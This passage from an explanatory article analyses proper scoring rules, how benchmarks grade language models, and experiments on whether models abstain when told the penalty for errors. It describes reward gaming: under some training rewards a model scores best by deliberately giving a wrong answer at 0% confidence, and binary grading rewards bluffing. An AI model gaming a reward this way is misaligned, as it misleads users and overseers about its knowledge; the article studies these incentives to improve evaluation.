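Now take 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and subtract the Brier score. Since y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, and so

y − (y − q)² = y − y + 2yq − q² = 2yq − q².

"Correctness minus Brier score" is therefore exactly twice the payoff from answering or abstaining, averaged over all thresholds. Damani and colleagues use it as a reward for training language models, and so does *RL-ARC* (2026), a later training method.

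Ten thresholds, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, are enough to check the result by hand. A system that states 80% confidence answers at the lowest eight thresholds, which add up to 3.2, and abstains at the other two. If its answer is right, it earns 8 − 3.2 = 4.8 in total, or 0.48 per threshold. If its answer is wrong, it loses 3.2, or 0.32 per threshold. Correctness minus Brier score is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 for a right answer and 0 − 0.64 = −0.64 for a wrong one, twice the per-threshold amounts.

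The average also shows why exaggeration increases the loss. A system that believes 60% but states 90% decides wrongly only at thresholds t between 0.6 and 0.9, where it loses t − 0.6 on average. Integrating these losses over that range gives 0.3²/2 = 0.045. In general, misstating a belief p as q adds a loss of (p − q)²/2, half of the extra Brier loss. Doubling the misstatement quadruples the added loss, because it doubles both the range of thresholds at which the decision is wrong and the average loss within that range.

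### Schervish's representation

Like the Brier score, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event, apart from some irregular cases, is a weighted average of single-threshold scores. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, trace this result to Schervish (1989) and to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill. In *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, Schervish developed a method that includes both proper scoring rules and simple choices between two actions as special cases.

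Ehm and colleagues write the single-threshold score as a loss. The loss is t for a wrong answer with confidence above t, 1 − t for a right answer with confidence at or below t, and zero otherwise. It measures how far the payoff falls short of that of an all-knowing decision-maker, who would use every right answer and no wrong one. That decision-maker's payoff depends on whether the answer is right but not on the stated confidence, so for any given answer the loss creates the same incentives to be honest as the payoff y − t.

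A short argument shows why the result holds for smooth rules. Let L₁(q) be the loss when the answer is right and L₀(q) the loss when it is wrong. A system with belief p expects pL₁(q) + (1 − p)L₀(q). If the rule is proper, this has its minimum at q = p, so its slope there must be zero:

pL₁′(p) + (1 − p)L₀′(p) = 0.

This must hold for every p. The two slopes are therefore tied together by a single function w:

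L₀′(p) = p w(p) and L₁′(p) = −(1 − p) w(p).

The slope of the expected loss at any other q is then w(q)(q − p). If w were negative somewhere, a small move away from the true belief would reduce the expected loss there, so w cannot be negative. Adding up the slopes gives back the losses, apart from constants:

L₀(q) = ∫ t w(t) dt, from 0 to q

L₁(q) = ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, from q to 1.

The first integral adds up the loss t from using a wrong answer at every threshold below q, and the second adds up the loss 1 − t from ignoring a right answer at every threshold above q. The function w(t) is the weight on each threshold. Conversely, any nonnegative weights give a proper rule, and the rule is strictly proper if every range of thresholds has some weight.

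A rule with a single penalty puts all its weight on one threshold. The Brier score has a constant weight of 2 at every threshold. The log score has a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) at threshold t, which grows without limit as t approaches 0 or 1. The spherical score's weight peaks at 2.8 for a threshold of 0.5 and falls to 1 at the ends. At a threshold of 0.99, where the penalty is 99, the log score has a weight of 101 and the Brier score has 2, which is why the log score punishes a wrong answer given with 99% confidence so much more heavily.

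### Choosing weights without knowing the cost

Someone who knows the penalty for an error needs only one threshold. A developer whose system serves many users may not know the penalty, and choosing a scoring rule then means guessing which penalties those users face.

Ehm and colleagues interpret the threshold as a cost-loss ratio, a term from the economics of weather forecasts. Suppose a town can grit its roads for 1 unit of money and would lose 4 units if frost formed on untreated roads. It should grit whenever the probability of frost is above 1/4. A town with cheaper grit and the same potential loss has a lower threshold. A forecaster can serve both towns by stating an honest probability, without knowing either threshold. But anyone who sums up the value of the forecasts in a single number must decide how much weight to give each town.

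The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, which amounts to an assumption about the penalties for wrong answers. Half of its weight lies on thresholds below 0.5, where the penalty for a wrong answer is smaller than the reward for a right one. Three-quarters lies on penalties below 3, and nine-tenths on penalties below 9. This could suit a trivia game or a brainstorming tool, but for a system that advises on drug doses, it puts most of the weight on penalties that hardly any user would accept as high enough. If all users face penalties between 3 and 9, the weight belongs on thresholds between 0.75 and 0.9. The resulting score would not distinguish a confidence of 20% from one of 70%, since every user should ignore the answer in both cases.

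The scale of the payoffs also acts as a weight. The gap between a right and a wrong answer is 1 + c on the usual scale of 1, 0 and −c, but always 1 on the rescaled version. Suppose an evaluator tests a model at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, as Kalai and colleagues did, and averages the four scores on the usual scale. Compared with the rescaled payoffs, the thresholds have weights of 1, 2, 4 and 10, so the highest penalty accounts for more than half of the total weight. This is reasonable if errors at a penalty of 9 do more harm in absolute terms, but a poor choice if the evaluator only wants to see how well the model adapts to each threshold.

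These choices can change which model looks better. Two invented models each answer ten questions and get five right:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence and results | 100% on two (both right), 37.5% on eight (three right) | 62.5% on eight (five right), 0% on two (both wrong) |
| Average Brier score | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Score at c = 1/3 | 3.33 | 4 |
| Score at c = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Score at c = 3 | 2 | 0 |

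Model A can identify two answers that are certainly right, and Model B can identify two that are certainly wrong. The two models tie on the Brier, log and spherical scores because all three weight thresholds symmetrically around 0.5. But a user with a penalty of 3 should choose Model A, while one with a penalty of 1/3 should choose Model B.

Ehm and colleagues propose plotting each forecaster's average single-threshold loss against the threshold, which they call a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster is at least as good under every proper scoring rule. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how the rule weights the thresholds. In the earlier example, the model that reports 80% and 60% is never worse than the one that reports 70% on everything. It does better at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8 and equally well elsewhere. The curves for Model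 A and Model B cross at 0.5.

There is little theoretical reason to prefer the Brier score's equal weights. Bruno de Finetti used a squared-error score to argue that a person's stated probabilities should be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, and showed that a betting argument leads to the same idea of coherence. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, give conditions under which other strictly proper rules can replace squared error in the scoring argument. Coherence therefore does not determine the weights, so an evaluator has to justify them by how people will use the answers.

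### When the model also chooses the answer

So far, the answer has been fixed and the system has only stated its confidence in it. A language model also chooses the answer, so it can improve its score by deliberately choosing a wrong one. Under the Brier score alone, an absurd reply to any question, given with 0% confidence, has a loss of zero, while a best guess with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, has an expected loss of 0.25. Damani and colleagues warn that two earlier training methods, one based on the Brier score and the other on a log score with its extremes cut off, reward only calibration and so do not prevent this strategy.

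Adding a reward for correctness removes the problem for the Brier score. An answer with probability p of being right, given with honest confidence, has an expected score of

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the most likely answer scores best. Damani and colleagues prove that honest confidence is best for any given answer, and that among honestly rated answers the most likely one is best. The second result also follows from the threshold average. At any single threshold t, an honestly rated answer is worth p − t if p exceeds t and 0 otherwise, so its payoff never falls as p rises. A less likely answer therefore cannot have a higher average payoff.

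The same repair fails for the log score. With a reward of 1 for correctness, the best expected score for an answer with probability p of being right is p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). An answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an answer that is sure to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, scores 0. The model should therefore give the wrong answer.

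| Probability that the answer is right | Correctness minus Brier | Half of correctness minus Brier | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

With the log score, a deliberate error beats every honest answer that is less than about 65% likely to be right. The middle column shows that the Brier score can fail in the same way if the reward for a right answer is too small. With a reward of 0.5, a deliberate error beats any honest answer whose probability of being right is between 0 and 0.5.

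Damani and colleagues derive a general condition on λ, the reward for a right answer. When confidence is honest, the expected score changes with p at the rate λ − [L₁(p) − L₀(p)], because the other terms cancel in any proper rule. The most likely answer is therefore best whenever L₁(p) − L₀(p) is at most λ for every p. (The last line of their derivation leaves out λ and reverses the sign, but the condition they state is correct.) For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so a reward of 1 is just large enough. For the log score, it is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite reward satisfies the condition.

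The difference comes from the weights on thresholds. An average of the payoffs y − t with weights w(t) includes a reward for correctness equal to the integral of (1 − t)w(t) over all thresholds. For the Brier score this integral is 1, which is why correctness minus Brier matches an average of real decisions. For the log score it is infinite, because the weights near a threshold of 0 are so large, so any finite reward is less than such an average would give for a correct answer.

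The failure shrinks quickly as the reward for correctness grows. With a reward of 10, a deliberate error beats an answer only if that answer has less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right. But a larger reward also makes honest confidence count for much less relative to correctness. A developer could also cap the log loss, but the score would then no longer distinguish between confidence levels beyond the cap.

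### Reporting a probability or abstaining

Correctness minus Brier score never makes abstaining the best choice if an abstention earns 0. Even an answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01 if the model reports 10% confidence. A model that maximises this score will therefore answer every question and state a confidence for each answer. Whether that is desirable depends on how readers use the stated confidences.

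Reporting a probability is useful because different readers face different penalties for a wrong answer. Suppose that half of a system's readers have a penalty of 1 and the other half a penalty of 9, and that the system is 80% sure of an answer. If it has to make one decision for everyone, only the average penalty matters, which is 5. The threshold is then 83%, so the system should abstain, and all readers get 0, including those for whom the answer would have been good enough. If it instead gives the answer and states 80%, readers with a penalty of 1 can use it and gain 0.6 on average, while those with a penalty of 9 can ignore it and get 0. The average over all readers is then 0.3.

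The case for abstaining is that some readers will ignore the system's stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues argue that in many applications it may be better to withhold a doubtful answer, particularly from people who disregard low-confidence warnings. They give no data on how many people do this, but the same example shows how the decision depends on that share. Suppose the system is 60% sure. Readers with a penalty of 1 gain 0.2 by using the answer, and readers with a penalty of 9 lose 3 if they use it despite the warning. Releasing the answer does more good than harm only if fewer than 1 in 15 of the high-penalty readers ignore the warning. At 80% confidence, the system should release the answer as long as fewer than 60% of them do. The argument for abstaining is strongest when confidence is low and the stakes are high.

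This disagreement also affects how to measure hallucination, meaning plausible false statements by language models. "Humanity's Last Exam" reports calibration error alongside accuracy and describes high calibration error as a sign of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues object that a model can have either one without the other. Their model that is always wrong and states 0% confidence hallucinates every time but has no calibration error. If a model instead gets every question right and still states 0%, its calibration error is 100%, although it never hallucinates.

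Correctness minus Brier score also gives these two models the same score, exactly 0. This is the right result for a reader who trusts the stated confidence, because someone who sees 0% will use neither model's answers and so gains and loses nothing. But for a reader who ignores the stated confidence, one model is perfect and the other is useless or worse. Proper scoring rules measure the value of answers to people who act on the stated confidence, so they cannot replace a count of the false answers that a system releases.

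Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, proposes that benchmarks count abstention as a third outcome beside right and wrong, and apply a proper scoring rule to the answers the model does give. But if the evaluator reports the average Brier score of the released answers separately, a model can improve it by abstaining more. The ten-question model lowers its Brier score from 0.20 to 0.16 by answering only the five questions at 80%, with no change in how well it judges its answers. If the evaluator instead subtracts each released answer's Brier score from its payoff, the threshold for answering rises. At a penalty of 3, answering is then worth p − 3(1 − p) − p(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above about 0.79, instead of 0.75.

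The threshold average avoids both problems if it starts at a minimum threshold instead of at 0. Suppose no reader has a penalty below 1. The evaluator can give equal weight to all thresholds from 0.5 to 1 and none to the rest. An abstention earns 0, and on the doubled scale an answer with confidence q above 0.5 earns 2y(q − 0.5) − (q² − 0.25). A right answer at 80% earns 0.21 and a wrong one loses 0.39. The best policy is to abstain when the probability of being right is below 0.5, and otherwise to answer and state the true probability. Readers with higher penalties can still apply their own thresholds to the stated probability, and readers who ignore it will not see answers that the system estimates are more likely wrong than right.

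## What benchmarks charge for a wrong answer

Most published scores for language models come from tests with binary grading, where the threshold is 0 and abstaining is never the best policy. In Kalai and colleagues' proof of this, a question has n possible replies other than abstentions, and at least one of them earns the point. The probabilities that the model assigns to each reply earning the point must then add up to at least 1. At least one reply therefore has an expected score of 1/n or more, while every abstention has an expected score of 0.

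The proof allows any beliefs, so it covers badly calibrated models. It also covers models that can search the web. Kalai and colleagues note in their 2025 preprint that binary grading still rewards a guess when the search fails to produce a confident answer.

A small penalty for wrong answers discourages only guesses that are very unlikely to be right. A model with no information about someone's birthday gains an average of 1/365 of a point by naming a random date, and a penalty of 1/364 of a point would cancel that gain. But a model that is 50% confident in a date gains on average by answering until the penalty reaches 1 point.

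### Ten popular benchmarks

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks that appeared on four leaderboards in mid-2025. Two, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each cover a single benchmark.

| Benchmark | What earns credit | Credit for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Choosing the right option | None |
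| BBH | Choosing the right option or matching the reference answer exactly | None |
| MATH (hardest level), Omni-MATH | An answer equivalent to the reference answer | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The right option or an equivalent answer | None |
| IFEval | Following the instructions in the prompt | None |
| SWE-bench | A software fix that passes the tests | None |
| WildBench | A mark from 1 to 10, given by a language model | Partial |

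WildBench, which uses real conversations with users, is the only one that gives any credit for uncertainty. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user in a meaningful way scores 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues point out that "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a reply containing falsehoods. If a grader marked replies this way, the incentive to guess would be stronger than under binary grading, because even a reply certain to be wrong could outscore an abstention.

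Several of these benchmarks also use language models to grade answers. These graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics, which further raises the expected score from bluffing.

The review covers a small selection of the hundreds of tests in HELM, and a few tests in the full set do accept "I don't know". One includes a question about who probably planted a bomb when a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. But a model earns that point by recognising that the question has no answer, not by admitting that it doesn't know an answer that exists.

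Ravikumar finds the same pattern in four older benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. MMLU and HellaSwag offer four options per question, so a random guess earns 0.25 points on average, while an abstention earns nothing. Developers also train models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so its grading can become the training reward.

### Two models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues show how scoring by accuracy alone affects a ranking, using two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and left 2.6% unanswered. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

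With a penalty of c points per wrong answer, GPT-5-mini scores 16.0 − 20.8c per hundred questions and o4-mini scores 20.6 − 76.8c. The two scores are equal when c is 4.6/56.0, or about 0.08, and GPT-5-mini is ahead at any higher penalty. GPT-5-mini's score reaches zero when c is 16.0/20.8, or about 0.77. Above that penalty, always abstaining scores higher than either model.

| Penalty c | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Always abstain |
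|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 20.6 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | −17.8 | 0 |
| 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 | 0 |
| 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 | 0 |

Someone who prefers o4-mini on these figures must accept about twelve extra wrong answers for each extra right one. The exact break-even points depend on the run. In a September 2025 OpenAI post, Kalai and colleagues quote results from the GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI published with the model. In those results, GPT-5-mini's "thinking" version got 22% of questions right and 26% wrong, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The same arithmetic gives break-even points of about 0.04 and 0.85.

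GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy does not mean that it was less able to answer correctly. Kalai and colleagues ran both models again with a prompt stating that only right answers earned credit, so they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of the questions unanswered and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. It answered about 62 more questions per hundred than before, which added 5.8 right answers and 55.9 wrong ones. The extra answers were right only about 9% of the time, so the earlier abstentions were worth making at any penalty above about 0.1.

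Kalai and colleagues also argue that such rankings perpetuate hallucination, because developers use benchmark scores to choose their data, model designs and training methods. The proof does not establish this, as it only identifies the best policy for a model that maximises its score. How closely developers pursue the score is an empirical question. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than an older model, so the release is something of a counterexample.

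Ravikumar grants that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all improved their models' abstention through further training, without any change to the main benchmarks. But he cites a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. That average comes from only two pairs of models. The evidence suggests that accuracy scores discourage abstention but do not prevent developers from training for it.

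### Tests that subtract points for errors

Some evaluations do penalize errors. Anthropic reports tests on factual questions in the honesty chapter of its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Kalai and colleagues describe the "net score" used there, which gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The penalty of 1 sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. They consider this arguably better than a threshold of zero but not right for every use.

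A net score can show changes that accuracy does not. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the card, that letting the model reason for longer often turns "I don't know" into a wrong answer. Each of these changes lowers the net score by one point and leaves accuracy unchanged.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built a benchmark around the same penalty. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The benchmark's index runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. Only three of the first 36 models scored above 0, according to Ravikumar.

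Scores have since risen a lot. VentureBeat reported a top score of 13, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, when Artificial Analysis launched version 4 of its general Intelligence Index. In October 2026 the company revised the benchmark to remove questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Gemini 4 Carbon leads the standings that accompany *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

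Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of all the questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon a "hallucination rate" of 11%, meaning that 11% of the replies that were not right were wrong answers, and the rest were partial answers or abstentions. Combined with the net score, this implies that about 58.6% of all its replies were right and 4.6% were wrong. Scores at other penalties can be calculated from these percentages, but only roughly, because the published figures are rounded.

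| Model | Right | Wrong | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.6 | 4.6 | 59 | 54 | 45 | 17 |

The ranking changes at a penalty of about 0.5. Always abstaining scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 when the penalty is above about 3, but higher than Gemini 4 Carbon only when it is above about 13. On these questions, at least one current model is worth consulting even when wrong answers are heavily penalized, which was not true of either model in the SimpleQA comparison.

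However, Artificial Analysis does not use the net score in its general ranking, the Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 of the index gives Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. In version 4, each had a weight of 6.25%, according to VentureBeat, so accuracy now counts for relatively more. Five of the other eight tests make up half of the current index, and those five give credit only for tasks that a model gets fully right.

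Using the hallucination rate as a score can penalize a model for answering correctly instead of abstaining. Suppose a model gets 80 questions right, gets 15 wrong and abstains on 5. Its hallucination rate is 15/20, or 75%. If it now answers one of those five correctly, the rate rises to 15/19, or 79%, because the same 15 errors are a larger share of the wrong answers and abstentions combined. The extra right answer adds 0.10 points to the Intelligence Index through accuracy and removes about 0.20 through the hallucination rate. With a fixed penalty for each error, a right answer is never worth less than an abstention.

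According to Ravikumar, the FACTS leaderboard, another test of factual accuracy, reports how often a model hedges as well as how often it is right. Reporting abstentions doesn't set a penalty for wrong answers, but it helps readers who want to set their own. They can use the shares of right and wrong answers to calculate a score at any c, as in the two tables above.

### Who sets the penalty

The SimpleQA comparison shows why an unstated penalty for wrong answers is a problem. Which model scores higher depends on the penalty, with the one that abstains more often ahead only when the penalty is high. Kalai and colleagues note in the preprint that only a model that is always right would be best at every penalty.

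The Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for its models, ranks an abstention above a wrong answer. This rules out binary grading but doesn't specify how large the penalty for a wrong answer should be. On the Nature figures, o4-mini does better on SimpleQA with a penalty of 0.05 and GPT-5-mini does better with a penalty of 0.10, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which of these two OpenAI models did better.

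Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to the real harm of each error. They also doubt that developers would agree on a penalty the test does not disclose, and compare developers to students who complain that an exam is unfair when it does not specify the deduction for errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose the open rubric, a question whose prompt states the scores for errors and abstentions. The prompt can give either a penalty for errors or the equivalent credit for abstaining. They prefer to state the credit because it is easier to follow. If an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer, a model should answer when it is more than 75% sure.

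Open rubrics separate what a model knows from how cautious it is by default, as the second run of GPT-5-mini did. They also give developers one less reason to reject methods that reduce hallucination. In a test of four leading models, withholding inconsistent answers lowered accuracy under ordinary grading but raised scores when the prompt stated the rubric.

Kalai and colleagues want to make the change in the main benchmarks, including SWE-bench, rather than in new hallucination tests. They quote Stanford's 2025 AI Index report, which found that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction". A model that does well on one hallucination benchmark but loses points on ten accuracy tests still looks worse overall.

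Existing benchmarks may need their answer keys corrected before penalties are added, because a penalty multiplies the effect of mistakes in the key. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of MMLU questions, and in 57% of those on virology. If the key were wrong on 6.5% of a test's questions, a model with perfect knowledge would average 0.935 per question under binary grading but 0.35 with a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer.

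Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that an open rubric can show whether a model adapts to a stated penalty, but not whether it would infer a suitable penalty from the question. Users rarely specify a confidence threshold, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. Someone who asks for an elevator's capacity expects the model to account for the danger of an error without being told. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests with hidden, context-specific penalties could measure this ability, although someone would still have to decide how harmful each error is.

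Ravikumar would leave the choice of penalty to the reader. He wants leaderboards to count abstentions as a third outcome and publish each model's score at a range of thresholds. To show the effect, he re-scored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024 at penalties of 1 and 2. Five of the models appear here, with their rank among the eight in brackets.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score at c = 1 | Score at c = 2 |
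|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | −5.4 (1) | −53.5 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | −22.6 (6) | −83.4 (6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | −7.2 (2) | −43.3 (3) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | −13.6 (4) | −32.9 (1) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | −14.5 (5) | −34.1 (2) |

At a penalty of 2, the two top-ranked models answered only a quarter of the questions and got most of those wrong. They rank highest because they lost the fewest points, and always abstaining would have beaten all eight models. A ranking alone would not show this, so Ravikumar includes constant abstention as a baseline. A model beats that baseline only when its selective accuracy exceeds the threshold. o1-preview has the highest selective accuracy of the eight, and it beats the baseline only at thresholds below 47%.

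Higher penalties for wrong answers also reward a model for abstaining more often on subjects and languages it knows less well, such as medical questions in Swahili. Ravikumar therefore calls for reporting abstention rates and selective accuracy by group, on questions of equal difficulty. If a model abstains more for one group and is right more often when it answers that group, it may be withholding answers it would give to others.

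A sweep needs only one set of replies, whereas an open rubric requires a new run at every penalty. But the replies in a sweep stay the same while the penalty changes, so, as Ravikumar acknowledges, re-scoring them cannot show how a model would trade coverage against errors. GPT-4o left only 1.0% of the questions unanswered, and its score at a penalty of 2 does not show whether it would have abstained more often if the prompt had stated that penalty.

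## Experiments that tell the model the penalty

With an open rubric, researchers can ask a model the same questions at several penalties and check whether its decisions follow the threshold rule. Suppose that, for each question, the model has a fixed probability p of being right and answers only when p exceeds the threshold t. If it abstains on a question at one threshold, it must also abstain at every higher one, so its coverage can never rise as t increases.

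The second condition is stricter. If a model answers questions 1 to 6 at a threshold of 0.5 and questions 5 to 8 at 0.75, its coverage falls from six to four, as it should. But it abstains on questions 7 and 8 at the lower threshold and answers them at the higher one, a pattern that no fixed set of probabilities can produce.

A model can pass both tests while ignoring the threshold, by always answering or always abstaining. Its average score is a further check: a calibrated model that follows the rule answers only when its expected score is positive, so its average should not fall below zero at any penalty. If the average is well below zero, the model's confidence is too high or its decisions do not follow the threshold.

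### Four leading models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. After each question, they told the model to abstain if the probability of being correct was below t, and said that abstaining would earn t times the credit for a right answer. They used thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

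The models abstained more at higher thresholds, but not nearly enough. The table shows their average scores per question, where always abstaining scores 0. Moon quotes the figures for penalties of 3 and 9 from Kalai and colleagues' supplementary data.

| Model | Penalty 1 stated | Penalty 3 stated | Penalty 9 stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
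| Grok 4 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Gemini 3 Pro's score of −1.50 at a penalty of 9 means that at most 75% of its answers were right, and fewer if it abstained on any questions. The same calculation gives at most 80% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the four at that penalty. Under the rule, every answer should have had at least a 90% chance of being right.

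Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as strong overconfidence, but a model that ignored the threshold when deciding whether to answer could also score below zero. The rise in abstention fits the coverage test, but an overall rate does not show whether a model's decisions on individual questions were consistent.

The same experiment tested a way to reduce errors. The model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. A model is more likely to repeat an answer it knows than one it guessed. The next table gives scores at a penalty of 1, with and without this check, and with and without the penalty stated in the prompt.

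| Model | Neither | Penalty stated | Consistency check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

With the penalty stated, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. On its own, the check helped Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 more than stating the penalty did, and it helped the other two models about as much. GPT-5's scores without a stated penalty imply that the check cut its wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%, a loss of 7 points under binary grading.

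The check also improved scores at penalties of 3 and 9. At a penalty of 0, where abstaining never scores better than answering, the model instead chose the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy by one or two points. The check requires two answers and a comparison for every question, and Kalai and colleagues did not adjust the scores for this extra computation. They also ran each model on its default settings, so the scores are a poor basis for ranking the four models.

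### Abstaining more without following the threshold

Moon applied the compliance tests question by question to smaller models. The main experiment used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Moon tested three checkpoints, or saved versions, of each model, for 12 in total. The first was trained on example replies, the second was trained further on preferences between replies, and the third was the final release. Half of the 1,000 questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts.

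With Kalai and colleagues' wording and a threshold of 0.75, all 12 checkpoints scored below zero, between −0.23 and −1.08. On half of the questions, Moon also added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the percentage of questions on which models abstained, and includes some larger models from a supplementary test.

| Model | No line, t = 0.5 | No line, t = 0.75 | No line, t = 0.9 | With line, t = 0.5 | With line, t = 0.75 | With line, t = 0.9 |
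|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 12 checkpoints | 24 | 20 | 19 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final | 80 | 70 | 68 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 8 | 4 | 3 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40 | 36 | 37 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 17 | 19 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17 | 16 | 14 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised average abstention across the 12 checkpoints from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed abstention (−0.8 percentage points). Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires abstention to rise. Even when the prompt stated no scoring rule, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

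A high abstention rate therefore does not prove that a model is following the rule. OLMo 3 abstained on 98% of questions at a threshold of 0.9, which on its own could be suitable caution. But it abstained almost as often at 0.5, when it should have answered whenever it thought its answer was more likely right than wrong.

With the line in place, the checkpoints nearly passed the question-by-question test, failing it on at most 7.6% of questions. Their behaviour would be consistent with a fixed belief that almost every answer had less than a 50% chance of being right, but such a belief would be badly calibrated. When Moon used a separate confidence score to select answers at a threshold of 0.5, the checkpoints answered 46% of the same questions on average, and 71% of those answers were right.

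Without the line, the checkpoints failed the test on more questions, 13.5% on average and 40.1% for the final OLMo 3. Not all of these reversals show that a model misapplied the threshold, because stating a threshold might itself change how sure the model is. Some decisions may also be nearly random. When Moon let the final OLMo 3 reply with some randomness, it made the same decision in all five attempts at the same threshold on only 45 of 100 questions.

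Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, average abstention was 24% when the prompt expressed the rule as point penalties, and 35% and 10% under two paraphrases. An instruction to keep the reply short lowered it to 9%. A sentence that permitted "I don't know" without mentioning any threshold raised it to 55%.

### Supplying the probability

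A model might ignore the threshold because it has no clear probability to compare with it. Moon tested this on 50 questions, using prompts that gave a model its own earlier answer, the probability that this answer was correct, and the scoring rule. The model then had to choose between giving the answer and abstaining.

Moon scored the responses on a scale where 1 means switching exactly where the rule requires and 0 means ignoring the threshold. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. Gradual switching scores low on this scale, so Moon also estimated the probability at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain. For the final OLMo 3, that probability rose from 55% to 68% as the stated threshold rose from 50% to 90%. For the final Tulu 3, it fell from 11% to 5%.

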